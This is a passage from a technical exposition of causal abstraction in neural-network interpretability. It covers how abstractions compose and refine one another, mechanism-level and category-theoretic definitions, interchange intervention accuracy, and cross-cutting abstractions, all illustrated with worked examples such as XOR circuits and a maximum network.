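The first map, τ₁, combines X₁ and X₂ into one variable, W, whose possible values are the four pairs of their values. The second, τ₂, keeps only the second entry of W, so Z stands for X₂.

Both steps are strong abstractions. In the first, fixing X₁ and X₂ together translates to fixing W, but fixing only one of them has no translation. For example, fixing X₁ alone at 0 leaves two possible values of W, (0, 0) and (0, 1), whereas fixing W leaves one and doing nothing leaves four. In the second step, fixing W at (a, b) translates to fixing Z at b. At both steps, the two routes agree for every translatable intervention, and every intervention on the higher model is the translation of some intervention on the lower one.

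The composite map sends (x₁, x₂) to x₂, and it translates all nine interventions on L, where the first step translated only five.

| Intervention on L | Counts in M as | Counts in H as, under the composite map | Do the two routes agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Yes |
| X₁ = a and X₂ = b | W = (a, b) | Z = b | Yes |
| X₂ = b | No translation | Z = b | Yes |
| X₁ = a | No translation | None | Only if U = a |

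Fixing X₁ leaves both values of X₂ possible, so under the composite map it counts as doing nothing. But when U = 1, doing nothing gives Z = 1, while fixing X₁ at 0 gives Z = 0. No equation for Z can produce both results from the same outside inputs, so no model with Z as its only variable is a strong abstraction of L under this map. Each step also has separate clusters, {X₁, X₂} for W and {W} for Z, so constructive abstraction as Beckers and Halpern define it also fails to compose. The example is a calculation from their definitions. They state a composition theorem only for uniform transformations.

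This happens because of the rule on ignored variables, the same rule that ruled out dropping the middle of a chain. H ignores X₁ even though X₁ affects what H keeps. The problem doesn't show up in the middle model, M, because W can only be fixed as a whole, so no intervention in M changes X₁ and lets X₂ respond. A chain of strong abstractions guarantees agreement only for interventions that translate at every level, and any others need a separate check.

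Geiger and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because the composite alignment gives Z the whole cluster {X₁, X₂}, and the definition does not compare interventions that fix only part of a cluster. This excludes fixing X₁ alone, so their constructive abstractions do compose. It also excludes fixing X₂ alone, even though H predicts the result of that intervention correctly. A different alignment, which gives Z the cluster {X₂} and ignores X₁, would include it. Both alignments give the same map τ from (x₁, x₂) to x₂, so under this definition τ does not determine which interventions are tested.

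A chain can also break when the middle model contains more detail than the first. In *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024) use a framework that specifies a probability distribution for the result of each intervention, without equations. Their maps between models may add variables as well as combine them. They prove that two such maps compose if the first is an abstraction, meaning that every variable of the target comes from some variable of the source. If the first map adds variables, the composite can fail to be a valid map. In their example of this failure, X₁ and X₂ are independent noise, and Y = X₁ + X₂ + further noise. The first map takes a model of X₁ and Y alone and adds X₂, and the second replaces X₁ and X₂ by their sum.

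The first map has to fill in a value for X₂, which it draws from the distribution of X₂ given X₁ and Y. That distribution has mean (Y − X₁)/2, so the sum X₁ + X₂ has mean (X₁ + Y)/2. In the composite, the "cause" X₁ + X₂ therefore depends partly on its own effect, Y, and fixing X₁ does not fix the sum. Buchholz and colleagues show that the composite does not respect interventions, even though each map does separately. In their framework, composing two maps to more abstract models always respects interventions, but a map to a more detailed model followed by a map to a more abstract one may not.

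### Three elementary operations

Geiger and colleagues also take alignments apart. Their rule for composing two alignments follows the clusters:

- The cluster of a variable in H consists of all the low-level variables in the clusters of its M-variables.
- The low-level variables to ignore are those that the first alignment ignores, together with the clusters of any M-variables that the second ignores.
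- To find the value of a variable in H, apply the first step's maps to its low-level cluster, and then apply the second step's map to the results.

They then prove that every alignment is a composition of three simple ones, in this order:

1. Marginalization drops the ignored variables. Where another variable's equation used a dropped variable, the new equation uses whatever determined the dropped variable.
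2. Variable merge turns each cluster into one variable, whose value is the list of the values in the cluster.
3. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value.

The proof follows the definition of an alignment. We drop the cell of ignored variables, bundle the variables in each remaining cell, and apply each cell's own map to its bundle. In the lit room, no variables are ignored, so we start by bundling B₁ and B₂ into a variable with four values. Merging the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) then gives A, which records whether at least one bulb is lit. We bundle and merge the outside inputs E₁ and E₂ in the same way.

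Geiger and colleagues connect value merge to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Naming crimson as the cause is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Merging the shades into "red" gives a variable whose values differ only when the bird's behaviour differs.

The decomposition theorem covers only maps and does not guarantee that a valid model exists after each step. Under the definition of Geiger and colleagues, a valid model always exists after each of the first two steps, marginalization and variable merge, if L has no feedback loops. Rubenstein and colleagues proved this for marginalization when no listed intervention acts on the dropped variables. Variable merge only groups the existing equations, and an intervention that fixes a whole cluster replaces the same equations in both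 models. The grouping can create a loop. For example, if X determines M and M determines Y, merging X and Y gives a variable that both determines M and depends on it. But the merged model has the same solutions as before under every intervention that fixes whole clusters.

Value merge is the step that can fail, because the definition of an alignment does not guarantee that merged values have the same consequences.

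A failure there is also a failure of the whole alignment, which follows from another short argument. Suppose that the step from L to M is valid, and so is the composite from L to H. Take any intervention j on M that the second step translates. Since ω₁ is surjective, j is the translation of some intervention i on L, and

τ₂(M's outcome under j) = τ₂(τ₁(L's outcome under i)) = H's outcome under ω₂(j)

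So the step from M to H must be valid too. Conversely, if the value merge fails, the whole alignment fails with it.

The same reasoning doesn't work for the first step, from L to M. Let L be the linked model, with X₁ = U and X₂ = X₁. Let M have X₁ = U and the wrong equation X₂ = 1 − X₁, and let H keep only X₁ = U. H is a valid simplification of both L and M, because dropping X₂ removes the error, but M is not a valid simplification of L. Testing only the final algorithm against a network therefore can't show that an intermediate account of the network was right.

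### The maximum network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with the network for the larger of two positive numbers, which the previous section introduced:

y₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)  y₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)  y₃ = x₁ + x₂  z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

They first drop y₃, so that z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂). They then merge y₁ and y₂ into a pair Y*. Finally they merge the values of Y* into two, with 1 meaning x₁ ≥ x₂ and 0 meaning x₁ < x₂. The last model first decides which input is larger and then outputs that one:

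Y* = 1 if x₁ ≥ x₂, otherwise 0
z = x₁ if Y* = 1, otherwise x₂

The printed formula for the value merge sets Y* to 1 when y₁ ≥ 0, a condition that always holds because y₁ is never negative. The following test instead sets Y* to 1 when y₂ = 0, which gives the intended merge.

This last model gives the right answer on every input, but it is not a constructive abstraction of the network, although Geiger and colleagues present it as one. The model and the network give different outputs under an interchange intervention with (5, 2) as the source and (1, 4) as the base. In the network, the source run gives the hidden pair (3, 0), and putting that pair into the base run gives z = ½(3 + 0 + 5) = 4. In the final model, the source gives Y* = 1, so the output is the base's first input, 1.

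Further swaps into the same base show what the network is doing (all of these are calculations from the equations).

| Source | Hidden pair from the source | Network's output on base (1, 4) | Final model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (0, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 2) | (3, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| (9, 2) | (7, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (2, 9) | (0, 7) | 6 | 4 |

If the source is (s₁, s₂) and the base is (b₁, b₂), the network outputs ½(|s₁ − s₂| + b₁ + b₂). This output depends on the source only through the distance between its two numbers, but the value merge discards that distance and keeps only which number is larger. A different equation for z would not help, because the sources (5, 2) and (9, 2) both give Y* = 1 but lead to outputs of 4 and 6 on the same base. Setting the network's output equal to the final model's shows that the two agree only if s₁ − s₂ = b₁ − b₂. In that case the swap leaves the hidden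 values unchanged, so the final model fails on every swap that changes them.

Merging the values of Y* differently gives a valid model. Let D = y₁ + y₂, which is the distance between the two inputs:

D = |x₁ − x₂|  z = ½(D + x₁ + x₂)

The equation for z uses y₁ and y₂ only through their sum, so any two pairs that this merge treats as the same have the same consequences. The network computes the maximum of its inputs by adding half the distance between them to their average, without selecting one of them. Both final models use the same clusters and ignore the same neuron, and they differ only in which values of the pair they merge.

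Merging a distance into a yes-or-no value can also be valid, if later steps only depend on whether the distance is zero. Geiger and colleagues handcraft such a network for a task with two pairs of shapes, where the question is whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. Each shape has a numerical code. Let p be the distance between the codes in the first pair, and q the distance in the second. The network then computes

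|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

for a small positive ε. If one distance is zero and the other is not, this equals ε times the other, which is positive. If both are zero, it is zero. If neither is zero, |p − q| is smaller than p + q by twice the smaller distance, so the result is negative for small enough ε. Whether the result is positive depends only on which distances are zero, so swapping in one unequal pair's distance for another's can't change the answer. Here the merge of all non-zero distances into "unequal" is harmless.

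### How errors accumulate

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that a good measure of error for approximate abstractions should have two properties. If M approximately simplifies L and H approximately simplifies M, then the composite abstraction from L to H should exist, and the errors of the two steps should bound its error. They use category theory to prove that their own measure has both properties for finite models.

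Not every measure does. For a single intervention i, the triangle inequality splits the error of the composite into two parts:

distance between τ₂(τ₁(L under i)) and H under ω₂(ω₁(i))
≤ distance between τ₂(τ₁(L under i)) and τ₂(M under ω₁(i))
+ distance between τ₂(M under ω₁(i)) and H under ω₂(ω₁(i))

The last line is the error of the second step. The line before it is the error of the first step after τ₂ has translated both states upwards, which may have made the error larger. For example, suppose τ₂ rounds sums down to a multiple of ten. If a sum is 39 in L and 40 in M, the error is 1 before rounding and 10 after. We can add the errors of the two steps directly only if τ₂ never moves two states further apart. Otherwise, we have to multiply the first error by the largest factor by which τ₂ can stretch a distance.

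Bounding the average error of two composed steps takes one more condition than bounding the worst-case error. The worst-case error of the second step covers every intervention on M's list, including those that come up from L, but an average error depends on how often each intervention occurs. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, define an average of this type, the Causal Abstraction Error. It draws high-level interventions at random, draws a matching low-level intervention for each, and averages the distance between the two results. By the triangle inequality, the average error of the composed steps is at most the sum of their separate averages if τ₂ does not increase distances and if interventions and outside inputs drawn for L and translated into M follow the distributions used to test the second step.

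The bound on a composite's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on this match. Stretching is not a problem here, because equal outputs remain equal after translation. Suppose a network and a middle algorithm M give the same output on 95% of swaps, and M and a simpler algorithm H also agree on 95%. H can differ from the network on a swap only if the network differs from M or M differs from H. If we measured the second 95% on the swaps that the first step maps from the network to M, each of these happens at most 5% of the time, so H differs from the network on at most 10% of swaps and the composite IIA is at least 90%. The bound doesn't require the two kinds of error to be independent. For five steps at 95% each, it guarantees only 75%. The true figure can be higher, because with a yes-or-no output two errors on the same swap cancel out.

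The guarantee fails if we measure the second step on different interventions from the first. Suppose M has a variable V with twenty possible values, 0 to 19, and outputs "yes" only when V = 19. H has the same variable but always outputs "no". If we fix V at each of its values in turn, H agrees with M on nineteen out of twenty, or 95%. Now suppose every swap on the network brings in V = 19. H disagrees with M on all of these swaps. Since the network agrees with M on 95% of them, it agrees with H on only 5%.

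The first step also has to be measured on the swaps that have a counterpart in H. If a network agrees with M on 95 of 100 swaps, but only ten of the 100 have a counterpart in H, all five failures may be among those ten.

Failures can also disappear for the same reason. The AND network from the first section agrees with the obvious algorithm on 26 of 32 swaps. If we merge V₁ and V₂ into a single variable that holds both bits, each swap replaces both hidden neurons with their values from the same source. The network then repeats its output for the source, which is correct, so all 16 ordered pairs agree and the IIA rises from 81.25% to 100%. None of the six failures has a counterpart in the coarser model, because each involved swapping one neuron without the other. However, the perfect score provides no information about how the two bits are stored. The output depends on the inputs only through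 the hidden neurons, so replacing all of them would reproduce the source's output in any network with this layout.

Méloux and colleagues point out that even perfect scores at both steps would not show whether the intermediate variables behave as the algorithm predicts, because IIA is computed only from the outputs.

Links within a model do not chain the way levels do. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that zero error from X to Y and from Y to Z does not imply zero error from X to Z, so testing an algorithm link by link can miss an error. A small example, worked out from the definitions, shows why. In both the low-level and high-level models, X is a fair coin and Y = X. In the low-level model, Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. In the high-level model, Z is a second fair coin.

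- Fixing X sets Y to the same value in both models, so the first link has no error.
- Fixing Y makes Z equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models, so the second link has no error either.
- Fixing X makes Z always 0 in the low-level model, because Y still copies X, but Z remains a fair coin in the high-level one.

The low-level model has a direct effect of X on Z that the high-level model leaves out. When someone fixes Y while X varies at random, this effect averages out, so it shows up only when they fix X and look at Z.

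## What it means for one abstraction to refine another

The lit room has more than one valid simplification. The coarse model used so far records whether any bulb is lit. Another model records how many are lit:

N = G  L = 1 if N > 0 or E₃ = 1, otherwise 0

where the outside input G is E₁ + E₂. This model is valid for the same five interventions, because fixing both bulbs fixes their number, and the bulbs affect the light only through whether that number is zero. Merging the counts one and two then gives the coarser model, without another look at the individual bulbs. The count model therefore refines the coarser one.

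In general, an abstraction of a low-level model L consists of a high-level model together with its maps. Let A be the abstraction with model M_A, abstraction map τ_A and intervention map ω_A, and let B be the one with M_B, τ_B and ω_B. A refines B if there is a map σ from the states of M_A to the states of M_B such that

- τ_B(s) = σ(τ_A(s)) for every state s of L, and
- M_B is an abstraction of M_A under σ.

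In the room, σ sends (n, l) to (1, l) if n is at least 1, and to (0, l) otherwise. "Abstraction" can have any of the meanings defined earlier, as long as the meaning stays the same throughout.

The condition on τ_B depends only on how A and B partition the low-level states. A suitable σ exists exactly when any two states in the same block of A's partition are also in the same block of B's, that is, when A's partition is at least as fine as B's. The count model's six-block partition from the first section is finer than the coarser model's.

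### When the condition on the models comes free

Suppose that A and B are both valid, that τ_B factors through τ_A as above, and that the intervention maps factor in the same way, so that ω_B(i) = ψ(ω_A(i)) for some map ψ. This is the case from the previous section where the first step and the composite are both valid, with M_A as the middle model and M_B as the simplest. By the argument given there, the step from M_A to M_B satisfies the two-route condition, so the condition on the models nearly follows from the condition on the maps. It doesn't follow completely because some setting of M_A's outside inputs might not translate any setting of L's. Comparing M_A with L would never test that setting, so M_A and M_B could disagree there. Exact transformations also require ψ to preserve order, which can fail if one intervention on M_A extends another but the low-level interventions behind them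 are unrelated. Neither problem arises for constructive abstractions as Geiger and colleagues define them, if σ also works cluster by cluster, because their outside inputs are ordinary variables and translating each cluster separately preserves order.

The argument also requires B to be a valid abstraction already. In the maximum network, the model that keeps the hidden pair (y₁, y₂) refines the model that keeps only the distance between the inputs. The pair also determines which input is larger, but the model that keeps only this fact is not a valid abstraction of the network, so it is not part of the ordering.

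Sometimes τ_B factors through τ_A but the intervention maps do not factor. In the linked model, where X₁ = U and X₂ = X₁, suppose A merges both variables into a pair W and B keeps only X₂. The second entry of W gives B's variable, and B's model is a valid abstraction of A's, so A refines B according to the definition. But as the previous section showed, B covers the intervention that fixes X₂ alone and A does not. If refinement is to mean that we can recover everything in B from A, the intervention maps must factor as well. For constructive abstractions, we can test this by checking whether each of B's clusters is a union of A's clusters, which follows from the rule for composing alignments. The test fails here because B has the cluster {X₂} and A's only cluster is {X₁, X₂}.

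### Comparing maps as well as models

The definition compares abstractions together with their maps because the models alone can be misleading. Let L consist of two independent bits, X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = U₂. One abstraction keeps the first bit and the other keeps the second:

| | Map | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first | (x₁, x₂) → x₁ | Y = V |
| Keep the second | (x₁, x₂) → x₂ | Y = V |

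Neither abstraction refines the other. Their high-level models are identical, so we can't tell the abstractions apart by comparing only the models. But the states (0, 0) and (0, 1) go to the same value under "keep the first" and to different values under "keep the second", so no σ can recover the second bit from the first. Similarly, the states (0, 0) and (1, 0) show that no σ can recover the first bit from the second.

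Two researchers who each report that a neural network "stores one bit and outputs a decision based on it" may have found different bits in different neurons. Without the alignments, we can't tell whether one result refines the other.

### Equivalence and the two ends of the ordering

Every abstraction refines itself, and because valid abstractions compose, an abstraction that refines B also refines everything that B refines. (Strong abstraction is an exception, since it doesn't always compose.) Two abstractions can also refine each other. If σ goes from A's states to B's and σ′ goes back, then for every low-level state s

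σ′(σ(τ_A(s))) = σ′(τ_B(s)) = τ_A(s)

τ_A reaches every state of M_A, so σ′ undoes σ, and the states of the two models correspond one to one. A and B therefore have the same partition.

If σ and σ′ both work cluster by cluster and the models have finitely many variables, mutual refinement is just relabelling. Each variable of M_B corresponds to its own cluster of one or more variables of M_A, so M_B has no more variables than M_A. The same holds in reverse, so the models have the same number of variables and every cluster contains a single variable. The maps then only rename variables and their values, as in a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The equations must match too, because we can determine a variable's equation by fixing all the others.

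The finest member of the ordering is L itself with the identity map. It refines every abstraction B, with σ = τ_B. The coarsest is a model with no variables, which has only one state. Both routes always end in that state, so the model is valid but makes no predictions.

Researchers usually want to keep a network's inputs and outputs, which makes the coarsest abstraction more useful. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes a task as a causal model with two variables, one for the input and one for the output. If a network performs the task, this two-variable model is an abstraction of the network. Under the definition of Geiger and colleagues, any valid algorithm that keeps the same inputs and outputs lies between the network and the task, because dropping the algorithm's intermediate variables leaves the two-variable model.

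### The ordering depends on the maps we allow

A wider choice of maps can make more abstractions comparable. Geiger and colleagues study the case in which τ is any one-to-one correspondence between the states of a model M and the states of a new set of variables. They build equations for the new variables from those of M. If F applies all of M's equations at once to a state, then the new equations applied to a state v* give

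F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

The new model's equations translate its state back into a state of M, apply M's equations, and translate the result forward. This model is called a bijective translation of M, and it is provably always an exact transformation of M.

The proof relies on a broader kind of intervention, which the previous section used to fix V₁ in the AND model with rotated hidden variables. An ordinary intervention replaces an equation with a constant, but an interventional can replace it with a new equation that depends on the old ones. Geiger and colleagues, who use this term, work with families of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions. Fixing two different variables must give the same result in either order, and fixing the same variable twice must leave only the later value.

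In the rotated AND model, where the rotation is by 20 degrees, the four inputs give these hidden values:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 |

The model outputs 1 when 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ = 2. The translated model, whose hidden variables are copies of x₁ and x₂, outputs 1 when they sum to 2. If we allow arbitrary one-to-one maps and the matching interventionals, the two descriptions refine each other, because the rotation has an inverse.

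If we allow only cluster-by-cluster maps, neither description refines the other. The first unrotated variable is 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂, which needs both y₁ and y₂, and so does the second. Partial maps might seem to offer a way out. On the four inputs y₁ takes four different values, and so does y₂, so a map defined only on those values could read the first bit from y₁ alone and the second from y₂ alone. However, the two-route condition then fails. Run the rotated model on (0, 1) and replace y₁ with its value on (1, 0). Both hidden variables are now 0.94, and the weighted sum is 1.77, so the output is 0. According to the map, though, both bits are now 1, and the unrotated model outputs 1. In the other direction, even a partial map is impossible, because y₁ takes four values on the inputs and no variable of the unrotated model takes more than two. (These checks are calculations from the definitions.)

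Restricting the maps can also turn an equivalence into a strict ordering. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, interventionals that fix a single digit of a number act just like ordinary interventions on a separate variable for each digit. One model might have a single variable for a number from 0 to 99, while another has separate variables for the tens and units digits. Their states correspond one to one. With cluster-by-cluster maps, we can merge the digits into the number, but we can't split the number into digits, because two high-level variables can't share a cluster. The digit model is therefore strictly finer, even though both models distinguish the same states. The number model lacks an intervention that fixes one digit and lets the other respond.

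Networks often store a quantity along a direction that runs across many neurons. For these cases, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines an iso-constructive abstraction, which is a bijective translation followed by a constructive abstraction. Some hypotheses about directions don't fit this form. Englberger and Dhami consider three concepts that lie along three directions in a plane. A point in a plane has only two coordinates, so fixing any two of the concepts determines the third, and no bijective translation can give all three their own independent variables.

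Englberger and Dhami also define a variant for probabilistic models in which the translation goes from high-level values to low-level ones. This lets us merge values that respond to their causes in the same way, even if their effects differ. Suppose an instruction decides whether a target is red, and a red target is then crimson or scarlet with equal probability. A bird pecks only at crimson. The usual two-route condition doesn't allow merging the shades into "red", because fixing crimson and fixing scarlet have different effects. The variant does, because "red" now stands for a random shade, and the bird pecks at red targets half the time regardless of the instruction. The merged model correctly predicts the effect of changing the instruction, but not the effect of choosing a shade.

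### Abstraction in the language of category theory

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, by Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, brings these definitions together using category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. They draw a causal model as a wiring diagram, with a wire for each variable and a box for each equation, or "mechanism". The model assigns a set of values to each wire and a function or a probability rule to each box. An assignment that respects the wiring is called a functor. They use "query" to mean a question about a model, such as what the outputs will be, given the inputs, if someone fixes certain variables.

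A natural transformation between two such assignments is a family of translations, one for each type of wire, that satisfies the two-route condition for every box. Translating the inputs and then applying the high-level box must give the same result as applying the low-level process and then translating its output. On this account, an abstraction is a natural transformation. If the condition holds for each box, it also holds for any diagram built from those boxes, so in practice only the individual boxes need to be checked.

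The paper distinguishes two kinds of abstraction by the direction in which they map queries. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one. In the room, it maps "fix whether any bulb is lit, at a value to be chosen" to "fix both bulbs, at values to be chosen". Once the values are filled in, a high-level query can match several low-level ones, because three settings of the bulbs count as "some bulb lit". An upward abstraction therefore maps concrete low-level queries to high-level ones, as the intervention map ω does. The paper proves that filling in the values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one, as long as every high-level value is the translation of some low-level value. It also proves that constructive abstractions are exactly the downward abstractions for queries about fixing variables, provided they match inputs with inputs.

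Englberger and Dhami form a category whose objects are causal models and whose arrows are abstractions. They then consider the coslice category of a given model, whose objects are the abstractions of that model. By the standard definition, an arrow from one such abstraction A to another, B, is an abstraction σ for which applying A and then σ is the same as applying B. The arrows of the coslice category are therefore the refinements among the model's abstractions.

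### Matching each mechanism

Constructive abstraction compares the results of interventions, and two models can agree on all of these even if their equations don't correspond one by one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* therefore defines a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction. Each high-level mechanism must correspond to a diagram of low-level mechanisms that runs from the clusters of its parents (the variables in its equation) to its own cluster. Running this diagram and then translating its output to the high level must give the same result as translating its inputs and then applying the high-level mechanism.

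The simplest examples leave all values unchanged and only split a mechanism into parts. For instance, a modeller can split a probabilistic mechanism into a deterministic function and a source of noise, usually in many ways. If Y is a fair coin flip whatever the value of X, then Y can copy a noise bit U, or it can be 1 when X and U differ. Both versions refine the same probabilistic model, but if X had been different and U the same, Y would have changed only in the second version.

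The main theorem about this relation says which constructive abstractions satisfy it, and the test uses only the causal graph of the low-level model and the clusters. For a high-level variable X, let α(X) be the set of low-level variables from which a causal path leads to X's cluster without touching the clusters of X's parents. It includes X's own cluster. The clustering is

- simple if α(X) never overlaps the cluster of another variable,
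- extra-simple if α(X) and α(Y) never overlap for different X and Y, and
- full if every low-level variable in the cluster of a non-input parent of X has a causal path to X's cluster.

Given mild technical assumptions, a constructive abstraction between deterministic models, such as neural networks, holds at the level of mechanisms exactly when its clustering is simple. For probabilistic models, the condition is that the clustering is extra-simple. If the diagrams don't allow us to delete boxes whose outputs go unused, the condition is that it is both extra-simple and full.

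The election example, with 99 voters merged into three blocs, passes. Every causal path into a bloc goes through the advertisements or through the outside inputs of its own voters, and these are the bloc's parents. So α of each bloc contains only its own voters, and the clustering is extra-simple. The maximum network also passes after we drop y₃ and merge y₁ and y₂ into a pair. The dropped neuron belongs to α of the output and to no other, and it reappears inside the output's diagram, which first computes y₃ = x₁ + x₂ and then adds the three hidden values and halves the sum. (This check is a calculation from the definitions.)

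A clustering can meet the deterministic condition but fail the probabilistic one when two variables share an ignored cause. In one of the paper's examples, W determines Z, and Z determines both X and Y. The high-level model drops Z and computes X and Y separately from W. Since Z belongs to both α(X) and α(Y), the clustering is simple but not extra-simple. If Z is a function of W, computing it twice gives the same value both times. But if Z involves a coin flip, X and Y share one flip in the low-level model, and computing Z twice would give them separate flips.

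Another of its examples fails even the deterministic test, because a high-level variable without parents has a cluster that another variable affects. A small model with the same feature, worked out from the definitions, shows why this is a problem:

Low level: X = U₁, Y₁ = U₂, Y₂ = X
High level: X = U₁, Y = U₂

Let Y have the cluster {Y₁, Y₂} and take its value from Y₁. The high-level model is a valid constructive abstraction, because nothing it keeps depends on Y₂. But the clustering is not simple, because there is a path from X to Y₂ and X is not a parent of Y. No low-level diagram can produce both Y₁ and Y₂ from U₂ alone. If we ignore Y₂ and give Y the cluster {Y₁}, the map from low-level to high-level states stays the same and the abstraction passes.

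Mechanism-level abstraction also avoids having to choose which interventions to compare, a recurring difficulty in the other definitions. For probabilistic models, the paper shows that we can define the relation from the mechanisms and the overall wiring from inputs to outputs, without mentioning interventions. Agreement under interventions then follows. It is an open question whether all constructive abstractions of practical interest are mechanism-level.

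Englberger and Dhami published a closely related definition a few months earlier, in which a causal abstraction is a natural transformation between two causal models together with an embedding of the high-level graph into the low-level one. Lorenz and Tull, in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction (Extended Abstract)*, credit them with independently describing a subclass of constructive abstractions in this way. According to the full paper, Englberger and Dhami's definition coincides with mechanism-level abstraction once it is corrected.

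Englberger and Dhami also state a theorem that their definition is equivalent to agreement on all interventional distributions. The example with Y₁ and Y₂ appears to contradict this theorem. If U₁ and U₂ are independent coin flips, the two models agree under every intervention on whole clusters. But merging Y₁ and Y₂ in the low-level graph creates an arrow from X to Y, which the high-level graph lacks, so the required embedding does not exist. Adding the arrow to the high-level graph restores the match, even though Y's equation does not use X.

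## How two valid abstractions can cross-cut

Two valid abstractions of the same low-level model cross-cut when neither refines the other. The two abstractions in the previous section that each keep one of two independent bits are the simplest example. To show that abstractions A and B cross-cut, it is enough to find two pairs of low-level states:

- a pair that A separates and B merges
- a pair that B separates and A merges

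An abstraction merges two states if its map τ sends them to the same high-level state, and separates them otherwise. One abstraction can refine another only if it separates every pair of states that the other separates. So if A separates a pair that B merges, B does not refine A, and if B separates a pair that A merges, A does not refine B.

The states can be ones that arise only under intervention, as long as both maps are defined on them. Because the test uses only states, it can fail to detect a difference in interventions. In the linked model, for example, merging X₁ and X₂ into a pair is finer by this test than keeping X₂ alone, although the pair model has no intervention that fixes only X₂. These two abstractions cross-cut only if we require refinement to preserve interventions as well as states.

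### Merging different values

Suppose a low-level model multiplies two whole numbers, which may be negative:

X = U₁  Y = U₂  Z = X × Y

One abstraction keeps only the sign of each variable (−1, 0 or 1). Another keeps only its parity (0 for even, 1 for odd). Their equations have the same form as the original:

sign of Z = sign of X × sign of Y
parity of Z = parity of X × parity of Y

Fixing X at −3 while Y is 4 makes Z −12, which is negative and even. The sign model gives −1 × 1 = −1 and the parity model gives 1 × 0 = 0, so both are right. They are right under every other intervention too, because the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, and its parity only on their parities. Neither model ignores a variable or groups two variables into one cluster, so it doesn't matter how a definition treats ignored variables or half-fixed clusters. Both models are constructive abstractions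 under the definitions of Geiger and colleagues and of Beckers and Halpern.

The test needs only three states, written as (X, Y, Z):

- (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 2) have the same signs but different parities.
- (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) have the same parities but different signs.

The two abstractions therefore cross-cut. A positive number can be odd or even, and an even number can have any sign. The abstractions are not independent, however, because zero is even.

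If the low-level model adds instead of multiplying, the two ways of sorting numbers still cross, but only one gives a valid abstraction. The parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum. Their signs do not determine its sign, because 3 + (−2) is positive and 2 + (−3) is negative. So it is not enough to find two partitions that cross. We also have to check each of them against the equations. (The calculations for multiplication and addition are worked from the definitions.)

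Programmers use abstractions of this kind to check software. In abstract interpretation, an analyst runs a program on coarse descriptions of its values, such as "positive" or "even", to learn something about every run that fits those descriptions. Geiger and colleagues point out that abstract interpretation is a special case of constructive abstraction, one where the models have no loops and each high-level variable summarises a single low-level one.

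### Keeping different variables

Two abstractions can also cross-cut because they keep different parts of the same mechanism. The example here is a small circuit built from XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The order of XORs makes no difference, and a bit that appears twice cancels out. The circuit has three input bits, a, b and c:

h₁ = a XOR b  h₂ = b XOR c  h₃ = b
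y = h₁ XOR h₂ XOR h₃

Since b appears three times in y and two of these cancel, y equals a XOR b XOR c. Two algorithms compute this in different orders:

Left-first: P = a XOR b, y = P XOR c
Right-first: Q = b XOR c, y = a XOR Q

The alignment for the left-first algorithm pairs P with h₁ and ignores h₂ and h₃. The alignment for the right-first algorithm pairs Q with h₂ and ignores h₁ and h₃. Both alignments match the inputs and the output to themselves.

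Under the definition of Geiger and colleagues, the left-first algorithm has to match the circuit whenever someone fixes any of a, b, c, h₁ and y, but nobody touches h₂ or h₃. Their equations therefore always hold, and

h₂ XOR h₃ = (b XOR c) XOR b = c

The variable y equals h₁ XOR c unless someone fixes y, and h₁ equals a XOR b unless someone fixes h₁. These are exactly the left-first equations. Each of the five variables can be left alone, fixed at 0 or fixed at 1, which gives 3⁵ = 243 interventions (including doing nothing), and the two models agree on all of them.

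The right-first algorithm works for a similar reason. Here we do not intervene on h₁ or h₃, so h₁ XOR h₃ = (a XOR b) XOR b = a, and y equals a XOR h₂. Both algorithms are constructive abstractions of the circuit.

Swapping activations gives the same result. The table uses the base input (0, 0, 0), for which the circuit outputs 0.

| Source (a, b, c) | h₁ and h₂ in the source run | Circuit's output with h₁ swapped | Left-first prediction | Circuit's output with h₂ swapped | Right-first prediction |
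|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Since each algorithm matches the circuit under all the interventions its alignment covers, both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The left-first and right-first maps cross-cut because each merges a pair of states that the other separates. If all seven variables are 0, changing only h₂ to 1 gives a state that the left-first map merges with the original and the right-first map separates from it. Changing only h₁ to 1 does the reverse. Neither changed state occurs in an ordinary run, but the first arises if someone fixes h₂ at 1 and holds y at 0.

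We can't get the pairs we need from ordinary runs, because both maps keep the three inputs and so distinguish all eight runs. Someone who knows only the left-first model can work out the value of h₂ in an ordinary run by computing b XOR c from the inputs, but they can't use that model to work out what happens if h₂ takes some other value.

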